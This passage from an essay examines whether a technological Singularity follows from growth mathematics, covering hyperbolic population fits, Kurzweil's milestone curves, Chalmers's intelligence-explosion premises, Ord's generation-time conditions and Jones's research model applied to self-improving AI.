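After that the formula went wrong very quickly. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the formula implied that the population would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

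Most of a hyperbola's growth comes near the end, so even a short extrapolation can cover much of it. Von Foerster and colleagues thought theirs was safe because it extended two thousand years of data by only 4 percent. But by their formula, the population doubled fewer than five times between the year 1 and 1958, and would then have to double infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years. They also ran the formula backwards for fun, and it dated the first human being to about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

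### More people, more ideas, more people

The formula was fitted to data, but it also had a plausible mechanism behind it. Biologists usually expect growth to slow as a population becomes crowded, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate. They form coalitions, and bigger coalitions protect their members better from nature. Births minus deaths per person should therefore rise as the population grows.

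In a 1993 paper on population and technology since one million BC, the economist Michael Kremer modeled why a larger population would grow at a faster percentage rate. He assumed that everyone has the same chance of coming up with a useful idea each year, and that everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Then 200 million people produce twice as many ideas as 100 million, and their technology improves at twice the percentage rate. In a poor farming society, better technology produces more food, so more children survive, until the average person is as poor as before. The population therefore also grows at twice the percentage rate.

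If N is the population and c is a constant, the growth rate is cN, so the population grows by cN² people each year and its curve is a hyperbola. With von Foerster's constants, a population of one billion would grow by about 0.5 percent a year, and a population of three billion by about 1.6 percent.

Kremer also tested the mechanism without relying on the curve. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated several populations. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed better technology. By 1500 the connected lands of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology. The Americas had farming and cities, Australia had neither, the Tasmanians had simpler tools than the mainland Australians, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. Five cases can't prove much, and the larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.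 Still, this is better evidence for the loop than another well-fitting curve would be.

Economic output is closer to what the Singularity is about, and it accelerated even faster than population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that from the year 1 to 1973, world output was inversely proportional to the square of the time left before the date at which the formula becomes infinite. Each time the remaining years halved, output quadrupled, as it would if population and output per person both doubled.

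### What broke the loop

The loop depends on extra wealth turning into extra people. This stopped happening in the twentieth century because families chose to have fewer children as they became richer and healthier. The world's birth rate is now about half what it was in 1960, according to Shendruk. Cohen says the forecast failed because von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

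This is a little harsh. The paper's subtitle says that the population will approach infinity *if* it keeps growing as before, and TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported in 1960 that von Foerster didn't expect this to happen. He wanted governments to set up a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the population steady by reducing the average family to just over two children. He and his colleagues thought this would be extraordinarily difficult. Average family size has since fallen most of the way to that level, in most countries without coercion.

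Fertility has fallen so far that demographers now argue about when the world population will start to shrink. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. A new model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a colleague puts the peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻.

### A new fit with a new date

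*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, by the physicist Yakovenko (2025), repeats the exercise with much better data, using population figures from 10,000 BC to 2023. It plots one divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity. The points lie close to a straight line from about 1700 to 2000, and that line would reach zero in 2030. After 2000 the points bend away from it.

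So von Foerster and colleagues were right about growth in the three centuries after 1700, but Yakovenko's results undermine their claim about the seventeen centuries before. Until 1700 the population followed a much slower curve, which would have reached a singularity in 3130. Then, around the start of the Industrial Revolution, the number of people added each year rose about fourfold. Von Foerster and colleagues had claimed that Queen Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years. If Yakovenko's curves are right, a prediction made in her time, even from perfect records, would have been off by more than a thousand years.

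Even the modern data don't settle the date. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. Yakovenko points out that a singularity in 2030, 2040 or 2050 fits the population up to 2000 reasonably well, with exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. He prefers 2030 because only that date also fits the years after 2000, but that fit depends on his own formula for how the curve bends.

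That formula replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, after which the population falls as fast as it rose. This already looks doubtful. The World Bank count he used was 8.062 billion in 2023 and growing by roughly 70 million a year, so it should have passed his maximum around the end of 2025. The formula also has the population falling to 5.8 billion by 2062, a loss of about 75 million people a year. Only a little over 60 million people now die each year, so deaths would have to rise enormously or births almost stop.

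Yakovenko explains the rise with what is essentially Kremer's loop, in which knowledge and technology make the population grow faster, and a larger population adds to knowledge faster. But he chose the formula for the peak because it stops the curve from reaching infinity, and the formula doesn't represent anything about why people have children.

### Kurzweil's stack of S-curves

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is meant to hold despite this kind of failure. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, but argues that by then another is ready to replace it. Vacuum tubes gave way to transistors, and single transistors gave way to chips with thousands and later billions of them. Fisher and Severini quote his phrase for the overall pattern, "a cascade of S-curves", which together produce exponential growth.

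A stack of S-curves can produce almost any kind of growth. Suppose that each new technology multiplies computing power by ten before it levels off. If a successor takes over every ten years, the whole sequence grows exponentially. If successors take over after 10 years, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, computing power becomes infinite within 20 years. If they take over after 10 years, then 20, then 40 and so on, growth keeps slowing, although a successor always arrives. The growth depends on how soon successors arrive and how much better they are. The law of accelerating returns doesn't explain either of these, but assumes that the historical pattern will continue.

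In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. His date for the Singularity depended on the threshold he chose. He picked 2045 because he calculated that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. If he had set the threshold at a thousand times instead, and computing power doubled every year, the date would have been about 2025.

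### Twenty-seven milestones

Kurzweil also plotted major events in the history of the universe and showed that the gaps between them kept shrinking. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) analyses one of these charts, which used a list of 27 milestones compiled by Modis, the physicist who fitted an S-curve to internet use. The list begins with the origin of the Milky Way and ends with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. For each milestone, Korotayev divided one by the number of years to the next to get a rate of change, and then looked for the curve that best fitted these rates.

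The answer was a hyperbola:

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Each milestone comes roughly halfway between the previous one and 2029. The list dates the Industrial Revolution to about 1775, which is 254 years before 2029. The halfway point is 1902, and the list dates the next milestone, a group that includes radio, electricity and the aeroplane, to 1900. Kurzweil had called the pattern exponential, apparently without noticing that his chart had a finite-time singularity.

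Korotayev then fitted a curve to a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had worked independently of Modis and used none of the same sources. The best fit was again a hyperbola, this time with its singularity in 2027. Each curve accounted for about 99.9 percent of the variation in its list. Korotayev admits that he had strong doubts about how Modis and Panov had chosen and dated their events, and that the agreement between the two curves persuaded him to take their lists seriously.

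The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the gaps in Modis's list range from six billion years to 45 years. Over that range, a curve can account for 99.9 percent of the variation on a logarithmic scale and still typically miss each gap by about 20 percent. The end date is also quite sensitive to the method. Panov's calculation, using almost the same list, gave 2004.

### Why recent events crowd the list

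A more basic objection is that people remember recent history in much more detail than the distant past. A list of milestones can give the discovery of fire and the invention of the internet one line each, but nobody knows how many inventions of similar importance were made in the 300,000 years between them and then forgotten.

Modis's list shows how this could produce a hyperbola. The period from 100 to 10 billion years ago can be divided into eight stretches, each reaching ten times further back than the last (100 to 1,000 years ago, 1,000 to 10,000 years ago, and so on). Six of them contain three milestones, one contains two and one contains four. If someone picks about three events from every tenfold stretch, the gaps between events will be proportional to how long ago they happened. The result is a hyperbola that ends close to the year in which the list was made, whatever happened in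 history. A scholar who made such a list in 1500 would have found a singularity around the sixteenth century.

Modis and Panov used different books, but that doesn't remove the problem, because they both lived around the year 2000. They also had to decide what counts as one event. Modis's milestone for 1950 combines the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik. If he had listed these separately, the gaps around 1950 would have been only a few years long, too short to fit the curve.

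The formula can now be tested on the years since the list was made. After the internet in 1995, it implies further milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. A supporter could suggest the breakthrough in deep learning for 2012 and AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, for 2020. Both were important, but each milestone is supposed to rank with the invention of agriculture. A supporter can always easily find something from the last few years that might turn out to matter that much, so this test is very hard to fail.

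The acceleration could still be real despite this objection, because population growth also accelerated, and nobody had to choose milestones to measure it. Korotayev cites a calculation by Alexey Fomin that, during human history, the world's population multiplied on average by between 2.5 and 2.8 from one of Panov's revolutions to the next. The gaps between revolutions shrank by a similar factor, as one would expect if more people produce more breakthroughs. But if population growth drove the acceleration, the acceleration should have ended when population growth slowed. Human ideas also can't explain why the same curve fits billions of years before humans existed.

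Korotayev thinks 2029 marks roughly the point where acceleration gives way to deceleration, rather than a Singularity. He thinks this change began in the early 1970s, when world population and output both stopped growing hyperbolically.

### The sceptics' curve

Modis reached a similar conclusion from his own milestones, although they became famous as evidence for Kurzweil's view. He thinks they lie on one large S-curve and that complexity was growing fastest at its midpoint, around 2000. He therefore expects the great changes to come further and further apart from now on.

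The standard S-curve modifies exponential growth by multiplying the percentage growth rate by 1 − N/K, where N is the current size and K is a ceiling. When N is tiny compared with K, this factor is almost 1 and growth is practically exponential. When N is half of K, the percentage growth rate has fallen by half. When N gets close to K, growth almost stops.

The sceptics have trouble with dates too, because it is very hard to estimate an S-curve's ceiling from its early part. If a quantity starts at 1, then by the time exponential growth would have brought it to 100, an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 has reached 91, and one with a ceiling of 10,000 has reached 99. If the measurements are off by 10 percent, nobody can tell the three apart, even though the curve with the lower ceiling will soon level off and the exponential never will. This is probably part of why Modis's forecast of internet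 use was far too low.

The explosive reading of the Singularity is compatible with physical limits, which guarantee that all real growth eventually slows. An S-curve with a high enough ceiling would still be a Singularity for anyone living through its steep part.

### When extrapolation works

Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead by extending a pattern because they know what causes it, and because gravity will work the same way in 2300 as it does now. Von Foerster and colleagues also had a causal explanation for population growth, quite possibly the right one, but the cause stopped operating within about a decade of their paper. They couldn't have foreseen this from their data, since hardly any of the estimates came from a time when rich families all over the world were having few children.

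A good fit is therefore reasonable evidence about the next few years, as long as nothing in the mechanism changes. For a date several decades away, the forecaster has to name the mechanism and check that every part of it will still work. Kurzweil's law and the lists of milestones don't describe a mechanism in enough detail to check. Kremer's loop does, but the part in which wealth produces more people to have ideas no longer works.

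AI could repair that part, since a richer economy could build more computers and use them to run more AI researchers, and their ideas would make it richer still. Hyperbolic growth might then resume without people having more children, at least until something else limited it.

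## When self-improvement produces a singularity, and when it does not

In Kremer's feedback loop, better technology fed more people, who then had more ideas. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion is a shorter loop because machines design better machines directly. Growth in such a loop can die out, settle into a steady exponential, or follow a curve that becomes infinite on a definite date. The outcome depends on how much each generation of machines improves on the last and how long each generation takes.

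### The argument in premises

Good made his case in a few sentences, so it is hard to see exactly where a critic should disagree. Chalmers broke the argument into premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI (the equivalence premise).
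2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+ (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++ (the amplification premise).
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Each line of Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters", meaning as long as no war, shortage or deliberate choice stops people or machines from building what they are able to build. Chalmers allowed centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step, and he wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years.

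He supports the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people could eventually simulate. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. A critic can reply that the brain does something no machine can do, or that evolution was extraordinarily lucky.

The extension premise depends on how people build the first AI. Having children already produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that getting better at conceiving them doesn't make them more intelligent. Copying a brain into a computer has the same drawback, because a more accurate copy isn't more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is different because engineers can improve the learning method or train the system for longer. Today's AI systems come from machine learning, so the premise is easier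 to accept now than it was in 2010. To deny it, a critic would have to think that human intelligence is at or near the limit of what people can build.

The amplification premise is the hardest to defend. It relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: if a machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, the best machine it can design is at least 10 percent more intelligent than the best its designer could have produced. At 10 percent per generation, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gain halves each generation, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, every machine is still better than the one before, yet the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent.

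Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because small differences between human designers can have large effects. Alan Turing's designs led to the computer, while an average person's would have led to nothing important. But this example compares two people facing the same problem at the same time. The thesis is about a long series of designers, each of whom has to find an improvement that all the earlier ones missed, and the easy improvements may be found first.

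An explosion could also be limited to certain abilities, with machines continuing to improve at programming but not at medicine or diplomacy. Chalmers replies that machines that are good at design could probably design others with the missing skills, though he leaves open how far this would go.

He thinks the most likely obstacle is that people, or the machines themselves, will choose not to continue. He discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. They agreed that the US government wouldn't try to prevent such machines, because doing so would only make another country more likely to build them first.

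### Faster is not the same as more intelligent

The 2 + 1 + ½ argument from the 1980s and 1990s is about speed, while Good's is about intelligence. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter asks what anyone would notice if speed exploded but intelligence did not.

He imagines a society of software people in a simulated world. If engineers run the simulation a thousand times faster, the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up together, so life inside feels the same. They would notice only if they could look out at the real world, which would seem to have slowed down a thousandfold. If the speed of the computers running the simulation grew hyperbolically, the inhabitants could live through an endless future before a fixed date on our calendar, without anyone in the simulation having to become cleverer.

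People outside could at first record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Eventually their instruments would be too slow to measure anything but coarse properties such as heat. They might not recognize the activity as intelligent, because perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might happen without anyone, inside or outside, observing it.

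The danger to outsiders depends on where the computing power comes from. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes a more and more efficient computer, and outsiders can watch from a safe distance. In an outward explosion, the computers use more and more matter, so outsiders have to compete for it or flee.

Researchers, unlike Hutter's software people, study a world that doesn't speed up with them. Hutter notes that a thinker who is faster than the environment has more time to consider each observation but gets fewer observations per hour of thought. A chemist who thought a thousand times faster would probably choose experiments better. But a one-day reaction would feel like nearly three years, and even a very good chemist can learn only so much by thinking about the previous result.

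### The power-law equation

The premises give no dates. To get them, researchers write the loop as an equation, usually this one:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level of AI technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent p describes how strongly the current level speeds up further progress. Doubling A doubles the speed of progress if p is 1 and quadruples it if p is 2.

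The equation can be solved by adding up time. A small rise dA takes a time of dA/(kA^p). Adding these up from the starting level A₀ to a higher level A gives, for any p except 1:

t = (A^(1−p) − A₀^(1−p)) / (k(1 − p))

When p is below 1, A^(1−p) increases without limit as A does, so A takes forever to reach infinity. Growth is linear for p = 0 and quadratic for p = ½. When p is exactly 1, the sum is a logarithm instead, and A grows exponentially as A₀e^(kt). When p is above 1, A^(1−p) shrinks towards zero as A rises, so the total time needed to reach infinity is finite:

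T = 1 / (k(p − 1)A₀^(p−1))

The table gives the time A takes to reach different levels when both k and A₀ are 1.

| p | Tenfold | Thousandfold | Millionfold | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 61 | 1,998 | never |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 10.0 | 29.8 | never |
| 1 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 | never |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.94 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 1 |

The curves for p = 0.9 and p = 1.1 would be hard to tell apart during the first tenfold rise, especially with noisy data. But percentage growth keeps slowing forever when p = 0.9, while the curve for p = 1.1 becomes infinite at t = 10.

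An exponent above 1 can come from ordinary effects. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) supposed that people add to the world's technical knowledge at a steady rate, while computers add to it in proportion to their total power. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, both grow exponentially. But if knowledge increases both the speed of each computer and the number of computers to the same degree, total power is proportional to the square of knowledge. With Moravec's choice of units, power and knowledge then become infinite after about 1.57 units of time.

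Moravec had started with a stronger assumption, that every new idea multiplies computing power by the same factor. He soon called this "surely too optimistic" because many ideas make earlier ones obsolete instead of adding to their effect.

More recent models take their exponent from economics. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that when AI systems do all the research and the number of computers is fixed, the usual model gives p = 1 + λ − β. Here λ is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The model therefore produces a singularity whenever λ is greater than β. Economists have to estimate both values from data. Ord also points out that A is the efficiency of AI software. If A exploded, the result would be unlimited labour of a fixed quality, which falls short of what Good described.

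### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Researchers use powers of A because they are convenient, but real progress may follow some other rule. For a general rule dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) is always positive, the time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ to infinity. There is a finite-time singularity if and only if this integral is finite. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) use the same kind of test in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, and show that progress at least as fast as the power law with p above 1 must become infinite no later than the date T given above, while p of 1 or less rules out such a singularity as long as k stays bounded.

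One growth rule, dA/dt = A log A, falls between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in finite time. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A is an exponential of an exponential. Starting from 2, A reaches about 168 at t = 2, 1.1 million at t = 3, and 4.8 × 10^44 at t = 5. It eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite at every date.

A small change in the growth rule can determine whether a singularity occurs. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) found that a rule very similar to A log A gives no singularity, but that squaring the logarithm produces one. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred a rule of the A log A kind in a 2003 discussion with Moravec and Vinge because he couldn't see how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge.

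Ord offers a mechanism that would lead to such a rule. If A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity grows slowly, in proportion to log A, then total progress is proportional to A log A. He admits that a little duplicated work, or slightly harder problems, could easily push growth back below this level. If A changed continuously, growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite would be unusual.

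### What changes when each loop takes time

AI systems improve in steps, because people or machines have to design, train and test each system before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this with the feedback howl between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps too short for most people to notice. The steps in AI research can last months or years.

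The rule dA/dt = A² shows how much it matters whether gains take effect immediately. If A starts at 1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Now suppose the same rule works in time steps of 0.1, so that each step adds 0.1 × A² and the gain has no effect until the step is over. The first step takes A from 1 to 1.1. The second adds 0.121, making 1.221, and the third adds about 0.149.

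| Time t | Continuous | In steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 1 | infinite | 6.1 |
| 1.2 | – | 19.7 |
| 1.5 | – | about 16,250 |
| 2 | – | about 5.6 × 10^103 |

The stepped version never becomes infinite, however steep the rule is, because only a finite number of fixed-length steps fit before any date and each one adds a finite amount.

Ord's general result covers steps whose length can change. He calls the length of one loop the generation time. The level A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

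- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many loops fit before that date.
- The gains add up to infinity, so that the loops take A past every level.

Both conditions are necessary, because a finite number of loops can only produce a finite total, and even the gains from infinitely many loops can add up to something finite, like the 21 percent in the earlier example. Together they are sufficient, because all the loops finish by the date in question and raise A above any given level.

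The gains don't have to grow. A loop that adds 1 each time meets the condition on gains, and so does one that adds 1, then ½, then ⅓ and so on, because the total slowly passes every number. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on are too long for the same reason.

Generation time, the length of one loop of self-improvement, is easily confused with doubling time. Suppose every loop takes a year, and successive loops multiply A by 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on. The average doubling time is one year in the first loop, then six months, three months and six weeks. These times halve as they do on a hyperbola, and they add up to two years. But after two years A has grown only eightfold rather than becoming infinite, because the faster doublings in later loops can't start until the earlier loops end.

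A supporter of the continuous equation might object that AI companies work on thousands of small improvements at once, so progress is smoother than a series of separate steps. Ord answers with a version in which A changes smoothly but the speed of progress depends on the value of A a fixed time earlier. This version doesn't produce a singularity either, so the obstacle is the delay rather than the steps.

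### Solomonoff's four years

The argument that speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after another six months meets both of Ord's conditions. The generation times, 2 + 1 + ½ + …, add up to four years, and speed doubles without limit, so there is a singularity even though each generation takes time.

This series is a later simplification. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing currently halves every four years, and that its rate of decline is proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. He also assumed that a fixed sum is spent each year on adding artificial ones. If that sum is enough, at the starting price, to buy the equivalent of the whole human computer science community every year, the number of computer scientists becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With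 a tenth of the money it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half.

A hundredfold cut in spending delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it, because the growth rate eventually depends on the square of the number of scientists. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations were breaking down, but he thought a growth factor of at least 100 in 11 years was very likely.

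Ord credits Moravec with showing how quickly the machines have to speed up to produce a singularity. If the first generation takes two years and the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the generation times add up to about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the first thousand generations would take 15 years, but the total would keep growing without limit, so the singularity would never come.

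### How short a loop can get

Generation times therefore have to shrink quickly towards zero. Ord thinks this is highly unlikely, since each kind of improvement needs some minimum time. A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades to design, and a better way of training a large model might take months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but these tools are only a small part of what makes it good at research, so the gains would probably soon run out if nothing else changed.

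Training runs for leading language models have been getting longer, which is the wrong direction for a singularity. The research group Epoch AI found that their length has grown by about 40 percent a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop because runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. The trend shows that more capable systems don't automatically bring shorter improvement loops, though companies chose to lengthen these runs and might be able to shorten them. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, similarly notes that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner.

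Slow training might delay an explosion without stopping it. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, modelled a period in which AI systems do all the work of improving AI software. If the first training run lasts 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long, and it lasts more than ten months unless the assumptions are very extreme. If the first run lasts 30 days, retraining makes the explosion take about twice as long.

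Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* ranks the software feedback loop as the fastest and the loop that includes chip production as the slowest, because chip production requires new factories. A software explosion could therefore finish before the first new factory opened.

### Infinite on one scale, ordinary on another

Walsh's objection that the same growth can be exponential on one scale and linear on another also applies to A. For example, a chess program that gains 400 Elo rating points every decade improves linearly in rating, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, rising tenfold each decade. Chalmers saw that this affects his own argument, because an intelligence measure that supports the argument can nearly always be rescaled into one that doesn't.

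A singularity is more robust than an acceleration because it is still a singularity on a logarithmic scale. Ord extends this to any two measures where one can't grow without limit unless the other does too. Researchers testing for a singularity don't have to decide which of these measures is the right one.

They do have to watch for measures that become infinite when nothing remarkable has happened. Suppose an AI system fails at 10 percent of its tasks in January, and the rate falls by one percentage point each month. On average, it fails once in 10 tasks in January, once in 20 in June and once in 100 in October. In November the average number of tasks per failure becomes infinite, but only because the system has stopped failing at those tasks.

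Ord compares this with an episode in physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained infinities at the event horizon and at the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that those at the horizon came from the choice of coordinates, while the one at the centre couldn't be removed by changing coordinates.

One of the best-known measures of AI progress has the same weakness. The evaluator METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly how many hours a task must take a skilled person before the model fails at it half the time. A model with an infinite time horizon could reliably do tasks like those in the test at any length. But it could still lack creativity or learn slowly, and another model might still be far more capable.

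Hutter had produced a singularity of this kind on purpose. In theory, there is a perfect way to play chess. Suppose perfect play scores 1 and a program's score I rises steadily from 0 to 1. If someone reports 1/(1 − I) instead, the reported score goes to infinity as the program approaches perfection. Hutter thinks the original scale is more sensible, because a program that scores 0.999 is only slightly worse than a perfect one.

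Hutter also doubts that general intelligence is unlimited. The formal measure he uses, which averages an agent's success over all computable environments, has a maximum of 1. An intelligence explosion is still possible, because humans may score very low on that scale. He doubts that humans are closer to the maximum than they think, but he can't exclude it.

### A steeper exponential, then a plateau

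Ord expects the minimum time per generation to limit progress before any ceiling on intelligence does. In the scenario he finds plausible, progress is at first exponential at the pace of human research. As AI systems take over more of the work, each generation takes less time and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generations are as short as they can be, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Eventually it levels off.

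If no doubling in Solomonoff's series could take less than a month, the first five would still take two years, one year, six months, three months and six weeks, or just under four years in total. The sixth would take a month instead of three weeks, and every later doubling would also take a month. On the date when the original series reaches infinite speed, the machines would be 64 times as fast as at the start. Their speed would then grow about 4,000-fold a year and pass a million times the starting speed less than 14 months later. If the ceiling were near a million, growth would slow down around then.

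Physics could set the ceiling on self-improvement, but a lower limit could stop it much earlier. Ord lists the limits of silicon chips, neural networks, and training data, which omits much of what people know but never write down. An explosion could therefore stop well short of the best possible mind, and two explosions could stop at different levels.

This makes it hard to tell from measurements where growth is heading. Suppose a measure of AI progress grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after. If the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure would increase about 310-fold in a year, but it would never become infinite. Jafari and colleagues want operators to estimate p from their own records and use it to certify that runaway growth can't happen. Ord thinks such estimates are useful evidence but can't settle the matter,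 because whether there is a singularity depends on how f(A) behaves at levels nobody has reached. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

### Which reading survives

The literal reading fails as a forecast because it requires self-improvement loops that shrink towards zero time, and no one has suggested how to design, train and test a machine in no time. The only infinities that could occur come from the choice of measure, such as the number of tasks between failures, and they would not be a Singularity in any interesting sense.

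The explosive reading still stands without a singularity because it doesn't require infinite growth. In the example with steps of 0.1, the delay removes the singularity, but A still passes 10,000 only half a unit of time after the date when it would have been infinite. Even a constant speed-up could transform human affairs. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the shape of the curve stayed the same, each year would bring a decade of progress. But the mathematics supports the explosive reading only as a conditional claim. Growth will be explosive if each improvement makes the next one easier or quicker for long enough, but not if the gains shrink as they did in Chalmers's 10, 5 and 2.5 percent example.

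The equations have little bearing on the horizon reading, which is about what people can know. Hutter's outsiders lose track of the software society long before anything becomes infinite, because it runs too fast to follow. They can still predict some things about it, such as that it will want more computers.

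## Whether AI research can speed itself up fast enough

When an AI system improves AI software, the same computers can run more automated researchers, which can improve the software further. But each improvement uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas tend to be harder to find. Self-improvement speeds up only if the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the work. Economists have a standard equation for this relationship, and in 2026 AI companies and outside evaluators published relevant measurements.

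### The standard research model

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe research in general. Applied to AI, it is:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much work an AI system can do on a given computer, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.7 because researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work, doubling their number makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency, δL^λ/A^β. If β is 1, doubling A halves this rate unless more researchers join.

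While people do the research, steady growth depends on hiring, because a fixed staff makes smaller and smaller percentage gains. For A to grow steadily, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so A grows λ/β times as fast as L. This ratio is r, the returns to research. If r is 1.5, a workforce growing by 10 percent a year improves the software by about 15 percent a year.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Their number depends on how much computing power C they have and how efficiently the software uses it, so L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives:

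dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the power law from the previous section with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth explodes if p is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β, and so r is above 1. This requires no new computers, because C can stay the same. When r is 1.5, a workforce that is 10 percent larger eventually makes the software about 15 percent better. That is equivalent to having 15 percent more AI researchers, who eventually produce a further gain of more than 20 percent. When r is 0.5, each gain is half as big as the last, and the process dies out.

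Ord writes the exponent p as r, which can confuse anyone who compares papers. The r and p used here cross 1 together but otherwise differ. For example, when λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, r is 1.5 and p is 1.25. Since each generation of AI takes some minimum time to build, "explosion" here means growth that keeps speeding up until something outside the equation limits it.

### Ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) provides the best-known evidence against an explosion. Chip makers kept to Moore's Law between 1971 and 2014, but at the end of that period they needed 18 times as much research as at the start to achieve the same percentage gain.

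The model already includes falling productivity, through β, so this finding does not by itself rule out self-improvement. That depends on how much progress the extra research produced. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while an eighteen-fold increase in research is only a little over four doublings. Each doubling of research therefore came with about five doublings of the transistor count, so r was about 5, far above the threshold.

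Bloom and his colleagues' figures for the whole US economy suggest the opposite. If research productivity halves every 13 years, research effort has to grow by about 5 percent a year to keep the economy's productivity growing by 1 or 2 percent. That makes r roughly 0.2 to 0.4. If an economy's research resembled this average, its growth could still slow down after all of that research was automated.

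So the finding that ideas get harder to find rules out an explosion in some fields but not in others. Even the figure of 5 for chips is probably too high, because chip makers also benefited from research in chemistry, optics and software that Bloom and his colleagues didn't count as chip research.

### Thorstad's case against the Singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad uses Bloom's results in a broader critique, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. According to Riley Harris's summary of the paper, Thorstad first places the burden of proof on the hypothesis's supporters, because it takes extraordinary evidence to support the extraordinary claim that machines will become many times more intelligent than any human within months or years. He then gives several reasons for doubt, including the growing difficulty of research, physical and financial limits, and the chance that one slow component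 will hold up everything else.

One of his arguments is that computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, even though the number of transistors on the best chips grew by about that factor, from 3,500 to 114 billion. A 2022 study by Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and modelling oil reservoirs.

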